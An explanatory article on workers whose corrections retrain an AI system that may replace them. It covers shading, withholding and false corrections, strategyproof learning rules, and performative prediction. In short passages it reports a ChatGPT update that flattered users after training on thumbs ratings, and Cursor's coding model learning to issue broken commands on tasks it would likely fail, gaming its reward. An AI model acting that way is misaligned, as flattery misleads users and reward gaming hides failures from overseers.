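# Strategic feedback from workers whose jobs depend on the AI system they correct

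## How corrections at work train an AI system, and what the corrector stands to lose

Companies often keep training an AI system after they deploy it. The system drafts a reply, a medical note or a payment decision, a worker checks and corrects the draft, and the company uses the corrections to train the next version. This adds little cost because somebody has to check the drafts anyway, and the corrections come from people who know the job. But the worker may also be the person a better system would replace, which would give them a reason to make poor corrections.

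A corrector is a worker whose edits, overrides, ratings or approvals of a deployed AI system's outputs are used to retrain the system. The employer is whoever deploys the system, retrains it and decides on the correctors' jobs and pay.

### From a correction to a new model

The system receives a case and proposes an output, which the corrector accepts, edits, overrides with a different answer, or rates. Software stores the case, the proposal and the corrector's reaction in a correction log. Engineers turn the log into labels, which are the answers that training treats as right for each case. Retraining adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs on the logged cases move towards the labels. The new version then replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

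Engineers can use an edit in two ways, according to *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a study of how large language models (LLMs) can learn from the edits in deployment logs. They can train the model to produce the edited text, as though the user had written out the correct answer. Or they can treat the original and edited texts as a preference pair and train the model to favour texts like the edited one. The second method requires a weaker assumption, because the edited text only has to be better than the original, not ideal.

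The simplest logs record only what users accept and reject. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses this data to train the model that suggests a programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

A person who does nothing in response to an AI system's output can still supply a training label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart from the user. It reports that users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and every other message got the label 0. In a workplace log, an untouched output is usually treated as correct instead, because the worker let it stand.

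### Robots, medical notes and customer support

Robot operators correct a robot by taking control of it. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot fold towels, pack a chain into a box and insert a screwdriver bit into its holder while an operator watched and took over through virtual-reality controls when necessary. The software recorded whether the human or the robot's policy (the model that chooses its movements) produced each action. The method is a form of imitation learning, which trains the policy to reproduce the movements recorded for a given situation. The robot received an updated policy after every five successful episodes, and a whole session took less than an hour.

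On the screwdriver task, the operator controlled the robot for 1,432 of 38,839 recorded frames, or about 48 seconds. The training procedure gave human and robot material balanced shares of the new data, so those seconds counted for roughly as much as the other twenty minutes. A few corrections, good or bad, can therefore change a model substantially. The operator also decided which episodes counted as successes, and the system discarded the rest. Gu and colleagues note that this may bias the data.

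Edits to text are harder to interpret than a takeover. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. From 30,000 such encounters in the United States, they estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may well have been right, since she may have seen a lab result or had a conversation that the model had no record of. But a model trained on her note learns to write down lab results even when it has none.

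To test this, the team simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, because no real edits of this kind are public, and trained three small open models on them. Training on the raw edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians had written but made them less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the team first undid the edits that the records didn't support, the models kept much of the gain with little loss of faithfulness. So even corrections from honest experts can damage a model if the employer trains on them without checking them.

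Workers now rate AI responses as part of their ordinary jobs, a task once left to hired annotators. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support agents compared two candidate replies to a customer and said which was better and by how much. They also recorded whether they would adopt the reply and why, marked whether the documents behind it were relevant, and named any missing knowledge. Each agent did this for about 11 cases a day alongside normal work. The feedback allows the model to be retrained weekly, whereas an update previously took three months, and the resulting model's replies had a 4.5% higher adoption rate than the old model's. To name missing knowledge, agents have to write down the policies and unrecorded habits they use to solve a case, and this knowledge is much of what makes an experienced agent hard to replace.

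### The claims desk

Suppose an insurer employs twelve claims adjusters, the people who decide how much to pay on a claim. A model reads each file and proposes a payout, which an adjuster approves or overrides. In a month, the model processes 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. At the end of each month, the insurer retrains the model on the log of approvals and overrides. Once the model's error rate drops below 5%, the insurer plans to let six of the adjusters go.

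The figures are invented, but the setting is real. *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Lemonade, an American insurer, automates about 55% of its claims, and that employment of claims adjusters in the United States fell by 21% in the year to May 2026. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that postings for entry-level adjusters have halved since early 2024. Neither decline is evidence that correction logs led to job losses, but both make it reasonable for an adjuster to wonder what her overrides are for. Taylor found some adjusters who worry that they are training their replacements.

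A corrector's stake is the money she expects to lose if the system improves. Suppose losing her job would cost an adjuster $20,000, counting the months without pay and the lower wage afterwards, and a better model raises her chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. Her stake is then 40% of $20,000, or $8,000, which gives her an incentive not to make good corrections.

Adjusters also have reasons to correct the model's errors. An adjuster who lets a wrong payout through may have to deal with the claimant later, and adjusters told Taylor that customers tend to blame them for the model's mistakes. Many also want the claimant to get the right amount. Learning how a particular adjuster weighs these reasons against $8,000 requires evidence beyond the arithmetic.

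### Shading, withholding and false correction

An adjuster who wants to hold the model back has three ways of doing it.

Shading means giving a correction that is weaker or vaguer than one's honest judgement. For example, the model proposes $6,000 on a water-damage claim, and the adjuster believes $10,000 is right but enters $7,000, which moves the model only a quarter of the way toward her estimate.

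Withholding means letting a known error pass, or keeping back knowledge that would fix it. If the adjuster approves the $6,000, training treats the wrong figure as the right one. She could also enter the full $10,000 but leave out the reason, such as a local building rule that applies to hundreds of other houses. The log then records this error properly, but the model has much less information to use on the next such house.

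A false correction is one that the corrector knows to be wrong. This includes overriding a correct output, as when the model proposes $10,000 and the adjuster agrees with the figure but changes it to $7,000.

All three make the next model worse than honest corrections would have. They affect the model's reputation differently, because many employers will judge it by the same log they use to retrain it. The obvious measure is the share of outputs that adjusters override. If the model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and honest adjusters catch every error, the override rate is 10%, which matches the true error rate. If they let 60 of the errors pass, the rate is 4%. If they correct all 100 and add 50 false overrides, it is 15%.

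| Distortion | True quality of the retrained model, compared with honest correction | Quality as measured from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Shading | Lower: the model learns only part of each correction | Unchanged if the employer counts overrides; higher if it adds up their size |
| Withholding (an error passes) | Lower: wrong outputs enter training as approved ones | Higher: fewer overrides |
| False correction | Lower: wrong answers replace right ones | Lower: more overrides |

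In the withholding row, the model passes the insurer's threshold at 4%, so the insurer dismisses six adjusters even though the model still gets one claim in ten wrong. Workers who withhold corrections to protect their jobs can therefore make the cuts happen sooner. False corrections do protect the jobs, at least for a while, because they make the model less accurate and also make it look less accurate. But they are riskier than withholding, because a false override is recorded under the adjuster's name and anyone who reopens the file can see that the original figure was right, while an error left uncorrected looks like an ordinary oversight.

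### When the log is also the yardstick

Developers have run into this gap between measured and true quality even where nobody's job was at issue. During the robot session on the screwdriver task, the share of time for which the operator had to take over fell. Gu and colleagues did not treat this as progress, and measured performance separately in 20 runs per task with no takeovers allowed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), trials with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was off. The company launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

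A model can also learn bad habits from gaps in a log. Cursor at first discarded cases in which its coding model, Composer, had issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those cases were never penalized. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken commands in the data as negative examples. Cursor could do so because it still knew which commands were broken, whereas an insurer whose adjusters let errors through has no record of which cases were wrong.

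The usual remedy is an audit set, a sample of cases that people with no stake in the outcome judge again. If outside adjusters recheck 100 random claims each month, the insurer will see an error rate near 10% however many overrides the log contains. This corrects the measurement but doesn't change the incentive, and in one respect it makes the problem worse, because an adjuster can now protect her job by withholding corrections. When the insurer relied on the log, an adjuster who stayed silent made the model look ready and hastened her own dismissal. When it relies on the audit set, the errors she lets pass keep the measured rate high, and the desk keeps its twelve people. Unless the audit also traces errors to the people who approved them, it gives her a safer way to protect her job than the log did.

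What a corrector does depends on how the employer uses the corrections, and the employer has reason to change its practice once it sees how correctors behave. A person's best response is the action that serves them best, given the rule or model they face. In an equilibrium, everybody is already choosing their best response, so nobody gains by changing course alone, but the outcome may still be bad. For example, the insurer might conclude that the log is worthless and stop learning from it. The adjusters would then have no reason to fill it in carefully, which would confirm the insurer's opinion. Monthly retraining adds another loop, because each new model changes the errors that adjusters see and therefore what they log the next month.

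### Honest error leaves the same traces

Correction logs contain many bad entries from people with no motive to distort anything. At a claims desk, the largest source may be disagreement between adjusters. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that when an insurer's adjusters valued identical claims, the median difference between their payouts was 43%. A $7,000 entry where a colleague would have put $10,000 therefore proves nothing about the person who made it. Experts also disagree at times about what kind of correction they are looking at. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits was a general improvement or a matter of one clinician's taste. Three judged each edit, and they were unanimous on only 16.

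Corrections can also be flawed because workers have limited skill and attention. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human interventions, found that real users correct suboptimally and in different ways. Operators may also keep control longer than necessary, so the recorded correction includes movements the robot already handled well. *AutoIntervene* (2026) attributes this to operators' judgement and button timing, and reports that the extra material dilutes the corrective data.

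The closest match to withholding comes from Airbnb, where Zhao and colleagues had reviewers compare what agents told the system with what they told the customer. One common error was that agents gave the customer an essential detail, such as a refund amount, but did not flag it as missing knowledge. Much of this went away when agents filled in the form during the conversation. Reviewers then agreed with their entries on missing knowledge 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% when agents filled it in afterwards. Forgetting or hurrying can lead to the same omissions that a suspicious employer would call withholding. Zhao and colleagues also warn that agents may tire if they have to annotate for long periods.

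Insurance claims can contain unsupported edits like those in medical notes. For example, an adjuster learns by phone that the damaged floor was oak and raises the payout. Nothing in the file shows that the floor was oak, so her override looks like a false correction to anyone who has only the file.

A single log entry cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the data do not record motives. Patterns over many entries can help. Ordinary disagreement produces errors in both directions, with some adjusters too generous and others too strict, while strategic distortion should favour whatever protects the job. But fatigue can also produce a one-sided pattern, because tired adjusters tend to approve. A better test is whether the gap between the log and the audit set grows with the stake, for instance among adjusters who would find it hardest to get another job, or in the weeks after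 the insurer announces its plan for the desk. The effects of fatigue should instead follow hours and caseload. Even this comparison is imperfect, because an insurer that has begun to cut staff leaves more claims for each remaining adjuster, so workload and fear tend to rise together.

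## Strategic classification and learning rules that resist false labels

An employer who cannot tell strategic corrections from honest mistakes may still be able to train the model so that workers gain little by distorting their corrections. Theorists have studied two forms of this problem. Strategic classification deals with people who change the facts a model uses to judge them, such as loan applicants who inflate their income. Strategyproof learning deals with people who supply a model's training labels and may report false ones. Workers who correct a model supply labels, but some lessons from strategic classification apply to them too.

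### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by counting books, parents could buy more. The paper models this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts some cases and rejects others. The Contestant reads the rule and may change his features (the facts the rule uses) at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the Contestant's original features, so it should pick the rule that works best after he has responded.

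Suppose a college wants to admit students whose true test score is 70 or more. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant, and coaching in test tricks costs 0.1 for each point it adds, so an applicant will buy up to 10 points if that gets her in. If the college publishes a cutoff of 70, everybody with a true score of 60 or more gets in. If it publishes a cutoff of 80, an applicant with a true score of 70 can just afford to reach it, while one with 69 would have to spend 1.1 to gain 1. The college then admits exactly the students it wanted, but those with true scores below 80 have to buy coaching to get places they already deserved. A student with a true score of 75, for example, has to spend 0.5.

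A shifted cutoff works well when costs are separable, which roughly means that each state has a fixed value and the cost of moving to a higher state is the difference between the two values. Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can then quickly find a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. For general costs, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is also hard to find a rule that is just better than the ones close to it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

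### What an employer can borrow

An employer can commit first, as the Jury does. It would have to publish its training method and its plans for the correctors' jobs rather than the model, which depends on corrections that nobody has made yet. Keeping the method secret is a weak defence because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. Adjusters who get a new model every month have many decisions to learn from.

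The employer can also try to predict the best response and allow for it, but this requires knowing what gaming costs. If each point in the college example costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, applicants can add 20 points, and the cutoff of 80 admits everybody from 60 upwards. If each point costs 0.2, applicants add only 5, and the same cutoff shuts out deserving students with scores from 70 to 74. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, give an example in which a designer who assumes the wrong cost does worse than one who predicts zero for everybody, and the loss has no upper limit. They propose estimating the cost by comparing people's data from before and after they responded to a model. An insurer could try something similar if it had kept corrections from when its adjusters had no reason to worry about their jobs.

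Finally, the employer can use audits to deter gaming. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the standard model. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about her assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught would leave her worse off by 2 than getting the loan. If the lender catches 5% of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so she lies. If it catches 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so she earns the credential. In general, the audit deters her when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is at least what she saves by lying. Here she saves 0.4, so a 20% chance is enough.

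By the same arithmetic, the threat of dismissal works least well on the claims adjusters with the most reason to distort their feedback. Losing the job costs an adjuster $20,000. Suppose that withholding corrections would lower one adjuster's chance of losing her job from 50% to 40%, which is worth $2,000 to her. If the insurer catches her and dismisses her, she loses the 60% chance she had of staying, worth $12,000, so the insurer has to catch her at least one time in six to deter her. A colleague whose risk would fall from 20% to 10% also gains $2,000 by withholding, but he has $18,000 to lose, so a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter him.

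Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, because audits also accuse some honest people, total welfare is highest when the audit is just strong enough to deter gaming. They also find that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. False accusations would be a serious risk at an insurer, since honest adjusters often disagree by thousands of dollars about the same claim.

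### How correctors differ from applicants

In strategic classification, people falsify their features, but the labels stay true. A student who learns test tricks changes her score but not her ability, and the Jury still learns from correctly labeled examples. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the field on this basis and excludes work on false labels. Correctors may instead falsify the label, as when an adjuster enters a false figure for an accurate claim file.

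The main remedy, moving the cutoff from 70 to 80, worked because each faked point reduced the faker's payoff by 0.1, which limited how far anyone would go. But an adjuster can type $7,000 as easily as $10,000. Without checks, nothing limits the distortion, so the insurer doesn't know how much to add back.

An applicant also cares only about the decision on her own application, while an adjuster whose job depends on the model's error rate cares about how it performs on every claim, including claims she will never see. The adjuster can therefore gain from a false correction even if she has no stake in the claim she is correcting.

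Xie and Zhang's *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) combines strategic features with imperfect human labels. In it, a college retrains its admissions model each year, partly on labels from human annotators who may be too generous or too strict. The annotators don't choose their bias, and it stays the same every year regardless of what the college does with the model. By contrast, a corrector's bias could change as soon as the employer announced a job cut.

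### Labels from people who want the model to agree with them

The standard example in the theory of strategic labels is the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from its shop managers' stock requests. Managers often asked for more than they needed when popular items were scarce. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) studies a general version of this problem. Each person holds one case. Its features are public, but only she knows its true label. She reports a label to the learning rule, and she wants the trained model's prediction for her case to be as close as possible to the true label.

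A learning rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. Some strategyproof rules are useless, such as one that predicts zero for every case, which gives nobody a reason to lie because it ignores what they report. The aim is to find a rule that people can't manipulate but that still learns from their reports.

The simplest such rule is the median. Suppose five adjusters value the same claim, and their honest figures, in hundreds of dollars, are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The mean and the median are both 100. If the insurer trains on the mean, the adjuster whose honest figure is 110 can raise the mean to 110 by reporting 160. If it trains on the median, she can't raise the result above 100, and reporting less than 100 would lower it, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

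The median also limits the damage from an extreme report. If the same adjuster reports 10, the mean falls to 80 but the median only to 95. Someone who wanted the model to pay 110 would never report 10, because that lowers the result under either rule. Only an adjuster who wants the model to be wrong would do it, and the median reduces her reward for lying without removing it.

Most models have to predict many cases, not a single number. Least squares, the usual way to fit a formula, extends the mean to this task by minimising the sum of squared errors. The further a report lies from the formula's prediction, the harder it pulls the formula, so people can gain by exaggerating. Minimising the sum of absolute errors extends the median, and a report then pulls equally hard whether it lies 1 or 1,000 above the prediction. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning*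 (2010), proved that this method is strategyproof if it has a fixed way of breaking ties. It also resists groups who plan their false reports together. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to versions that give some people's errors more weight than others'.

Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein studied yes-or-no labels in *Algorithms for Strategyproof Classification* (2012). According to Chen and colleagues, they got strong positive results when either the learner has only two classifiers to choose between or everyone cares about the same set of cases. A claims desk resembles the second situation, since the adjusters all work with the same model.

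### The price in accuracy

A strategyproof rule gives up some accuracy even when everyone is honest. Suppose three adjusters value a claim at 100 and two at 200. The median, which is strategyproof, is 100 and has a total squared error of 20,000, while the mean is 140 and has a total squared error of 12,000. If the two high figures come from adjusters who know that the floor was oak, the median leaves out that information.

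Chen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every strategyproof rule has at least twice the squared error of least squares on honest labels, but they could not determine how much higher the ratio must be. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest achievable worst-case ratio is d + 1 for a formula with d adjustable numbers. The ratio is therefore 2 for fitting a single figure and 21 for a payout formula with 20 adjustable numbers. Huang and colleagues' rule achieves this ratio by minimising absolute errors, with more weight on cases whose predictions the formula can change most. The result covers only linear formulas, and they list deep learning among the directions for further work.

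Choosing the rule at random can lower the price. To set a single figure, the insurer could use the mean of the adjusters' reports half the time and one randomly chosen report the other half. Suppose one of five adjusters exaggerates by $500. When the insurer uses the mean, her lie moves the figure by $100, and since this happens half the time, she gains at most $50 on average. But one time in ten the insurer uses her own report, and the figure misses her true value by $500, an average loss of $50. She therefore gains nothing by lying, and the price falls from 2 to 1.5. Huang and colleagues extend the idea to longer formulas and keep the price below 2 however many adjustable numbers there are. This works if people's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the error. If it grows with the square of the error, randomizing doesn't help and the price is again d + 1.

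*The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) shows that once everyone is playing a best response, the result is the same as some strategyproof rule would have produced from honest reports. In the example with five adjusters, suppose that reports must lie between 0 and 200. The two who want less than 100 report 0, the two who want more report 200, and the one in the middle reports 100. The mean is 100, which is the median of their honest figures. So an employer who uses a rule that workers can game, such as least squares, doesn't get the accuracy of least squares on honest labels once they game it.

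People seem to respond to the choice of rule. In a laboratory study by Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015), cited by Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line.

### Learning from comparisons

Many AI systems learn from comparisons instead of numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and engineers fit a reward model that predicts which output people prefer. The system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators have reason to act strategically once they understand how training combines their answers.

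*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses k labellers, each of whom wants the final system to follow her own preferences. A labeller scores an output by adding up its features, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. The designer wants the system with the highest welfare, which is the average score across labellers.

Adding up everyone's weights gives labellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. Style A scores ½ on both features, and style B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against ¾. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity. Her false weight cancels the other labeller's true one, so only brevity counts and B wins. Her own score rises from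 ½ to ¾, but the total under both labellers' true weights falls from 1 to ¾.

A single lying labeller can reduce welfare from close to its maximum to almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for a published method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. In their example, nearly all welfare comes from one feature, which everyone but the liar values mildly. A rival output has none of that feature, a tiny amount of something the liar enjoys, and a great deal of a third feature that nobody cares about. The liar claims a weight on the third feature equal to the other labellers' weights combined, and the rival output wins. The researchers also show that labellers can manipulate another method, MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect the labeller who does worst.

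Strategyproof methods avoid such manipulation, but without further assumptions they can perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method reaches at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. With twelve labellers, that is about 8%. The proof treats training as an election, with possible system behaviours as candidates and labellers as voters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and never rewards strategic voting, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite.

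A dictatorship can pick a behaviour that is much worse for the group as a whole. Suppose labeller 1 likes behaviour A best and behaviour B almost as much, while the other eleven like B best and get almost nothing from A. The dictatorship of labeller 1 picks A, for a total value of about 1, when B would have given about 12. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. If each of the twelve has a different favourite and all share the same second choice, which they like almost as much, the lottery always picks a behaviour that only one person likes.

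The median was an exception to this result because an adjuster always preferred a figure closer to her own. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a similar exception in RLHF. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first uses maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) to estimate each labeller's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error. For each feature, it takes the median weight across labellers. It then chooses the system with the highest welfare under the least favourable weights within those margins.

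The proof depends on the strong assumption that the designer can set each feature independently. The best system then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the signs of the medians matter. A labeller who likes brevity therefore can't gain by lying about it. If the median weight on brevity is positive, the system is already as brief as possible. If it is negative, her honest weight is already above the median, so exaggerating it would leave the median unchanged.

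This argument holds exactly only if each labeller's weights are known. With a limited number of comparisons, an estimation error can flip a sign, so a small incentive to lie remains. The limit on what a liar can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover the full range of systems that a false report might bring about. If they do, the system approaches the best possible welfare as the number of labellers grows, but the data requirements grow quickly because one term in the formula for lost welfare increases with the number of labellers. When that number doubles, each labeller has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant.

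The assumptions are demanding. The designer must be able to set every feature independently, which is often impossible. For example, a reply can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. Preferences must also be weighted sums of features the designer already knows.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable to false labels when labellers are perfectly consistent. A comparison then shows which output a person prefers but not how strongly, so nobody can exaggerate. The trained system has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery that draws a labeller for each query and follows her choice, so nobody gains by voting against the output she prefers. This result requires training queries that resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Such lotteries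 can perform very badly in theory, for instance when most people have a weak preference and a few have a strong opposite one. In the paper's tests on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and moral dilemmas, the loss was limited.

### When most correctors share a stake

These rules work as intended if each labeller wants a model close to her own honest view and the labellers together represent the goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume the second condition, taking the labellers to be representative of the people the system should serve.

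Both conditions can fail at the claims desk. None of the twelve adjusters knows whether she would keep her job if the model improved, so each may want it to perform worse than she could make it perform. A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to hide what they want the model to do. But the insurer needs to know what the adjusters believe about each claim, and an adjuster with a stake in the model's failure may want it to give an answer she believes is wrong.

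Suppose the model proposes 60 for the claim that the five adjusters honestly value at 90 to 110. If each adjuster moves only a quarter of the way from 60 to her own figure, the reports run from 67.5 to 72.5. The median and the mean are both 70, so the median offers no protection when everybody distorts in the same direction.

The median can even do worse than the mean. Suppose the adjusters who believe in 90 and 95 report those figures and the other three approve the model's 60. The mean of the five figures is 73, but the median is 60. By approving the output, the three all submit the same false figure without having to coordinate. The proofs that the method resists manipulation by groups don't cover this case, since they apply to groups whose members each want predictions close to their true labels.

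Wojtowicz and colleagues treat unanimity as a basic requirement for a rule. If everyone has the same preferences, a unanimous rule delivers what they all want. This is plainly desirable when a group of citizens is choosing how a public system should behave, but if twelve adjusters would all be better off with a poor model, the rule delivers a poor model.

The insurer could give less weight to reports from adjusters with a large stake. Chen and colleagues' proof allows unequal weights as long as they don't depend on what people report, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever decides who enters the labelling pool already sets the weights. But the insurer would have to know which adjusters have a large stake, and those adjusters may be the people who know most about difficult claims.

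The insurer can also add figures from people with no stake. As Chen and colleagues recount, Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that any strategyproof rule for choosing a single number that treats everyone alike must take the median of the reports together with some fixed values. Suppose four outside adjusters each value the claim at 100, and the insurer takes the median of all nine figures. If three of its own five adjusters approve the 60, the median is 95 instead of 60. If all five approve it, the median is still 60. Complete protection would take more outsiders than insiders on every claim, and an insurer that paid for that would have little need for its own adjusters' corrections.

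In practice, a correction log usually holds only one person's judgement of each case, so taking the median for each case cannot filter out a false figure. Minimising absolute errors helps because it fits one formula to many similar claims from different adjusters, but it offers little protection where one adjuster handles all the claims of a certain kind. No method of combining reports can recover knowledge that nobody entered, such as a local building rule.

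The median is still useful when only a minority of correctors has a stake, or when the main problem is honest disagreement. When most correctors would lose from a better model, the employer has to change their incentives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses strategyproof RLHF alongside older schemes that pay people for truthful reports. Unlike the median, these payments can offset a corrector's stake.

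## Performative prediction: what repeated retraining does with strategic corrections

The learning rules in the previous section train a model once, on a fixed set of reports. When an insurer retrains every month, each new model changes what its adjusters stand to lose and therefore what they report next. Over many rounds the distortions might fade, settle at some level or grow. The theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later learn from, helps predict which will happen.

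### Models that change their own data

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge her more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a general framework. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases and labels come from a fixed distribution, whichever model is deployed. The framework replaces that distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Strategic classification is a special case in which applicants change their features. At a claims desk, the adjusters change their labels while the files stay the same.

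To retrain, the employer deploys a model, collects data from D(θ), finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, then deploys that one and repeats the process. The loss measures how far an output is from its label, for example by squared error.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when every model is evaluated on the data it would produce if deployed.

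Stable and optimal models can differ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a lending example, adapted from a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose that 70% of applicants with good records would repay if there were no model. The model predicts a repayment rate above 50% for them, and each percentage point above 50% raises the share who repay by 0.2 points, perhaps because they get better terms. For applicants with bad records, the figures are mirrored below 50%. The stable model predicts 75% for good records, and 75% of them repay. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only 77% repay. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme predictions move both groups' repayment rates further from 50%, which makes repayment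 easier to predict.

An employer who looks for the model with the lowest loss on its correction log may therefore find one that correctors seldom contradict, whether or not it is right.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by 1, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε. The gap between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
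- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and so how firmly the data pin that model down.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most by which its slope can change when the parameters or the data change by 1.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares two models before and after a round of retraining. If their parameters differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε. This shifts the slope of the loss by at most εβ, so if the loss has curvature γ, the retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together.

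A further theorem limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal one to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by 1. Stable and optimal models are therefore close together if the data respond only weakly to the model.

Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles because ε is too large. Without strong convexity, it can jump between two extremes forever for any ε above zero. A large neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly cover such networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes extensions that put the conditions on a model's outputs instead of its parameters, which makes them easier for neural networks to satisfy. Other extensions drop convexity but guarantee only an approximately stable result.

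### Example 1: adjusters who push back

The figures in this example are an illustration, not data. A certain kind of water-damage claim deserves a payout of 100, in hundreds of dollars, and the model starts by proposing 60. The model is a single number, θ. The adjusters are honest while it stands at 60, but as it improves they begin to worry about their jobs and lower their reports. Their mean report is

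100 − s(θ − 60),

where s is the number of points they take off for each point the model has gained. If the insurer minimises squared error, each retraining sets θ equal to the mean report.

With s = 0.5, the adjusters first report 100, so retraining moves the model from 60 to 100. They then subtract half of the 40 points it gained, and the model falls to 80. Further retraining moves it to 90, 85 and 87.5, and it settles at 86.7. At that point the adjusters' reports also average 86.7, so retraining no longer changes the model.

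With s = 1.2, the model goes from 60 to 100, 52, 109.6, 40.5 and 123.4, and the swings keep growing. The formula becomes unrealistic at this point, since it implies that adjusters report more than the true figure whenever the model drops below 60. But if they reported 100 in those months, the model would still alternate between 100 and 52 forever.

The theorem predicts both results. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so γ/β is 1. The sensitivity ε equals s, because moving the model by one point moves the reports by s points. Retraining therefore converges when s is 0.5 and fails to converge when s is 1.2.

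A staffing plan with a fixed threshold can rule out any stable model. Suppose the adjusters report 100 when the model is below 80 but report 60 once it reaches 80, because they expect cuts to begin there. Repeated retraining then moves the model back and forth between 100 and 60. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of the same form. No value of ε describes this response, since a tiny change in the model around 80 moves the reports by 40 points. An insurer that announces it will dismiss six adjusters once the error rate falls below 5% gives its staff a reason to respond this way.

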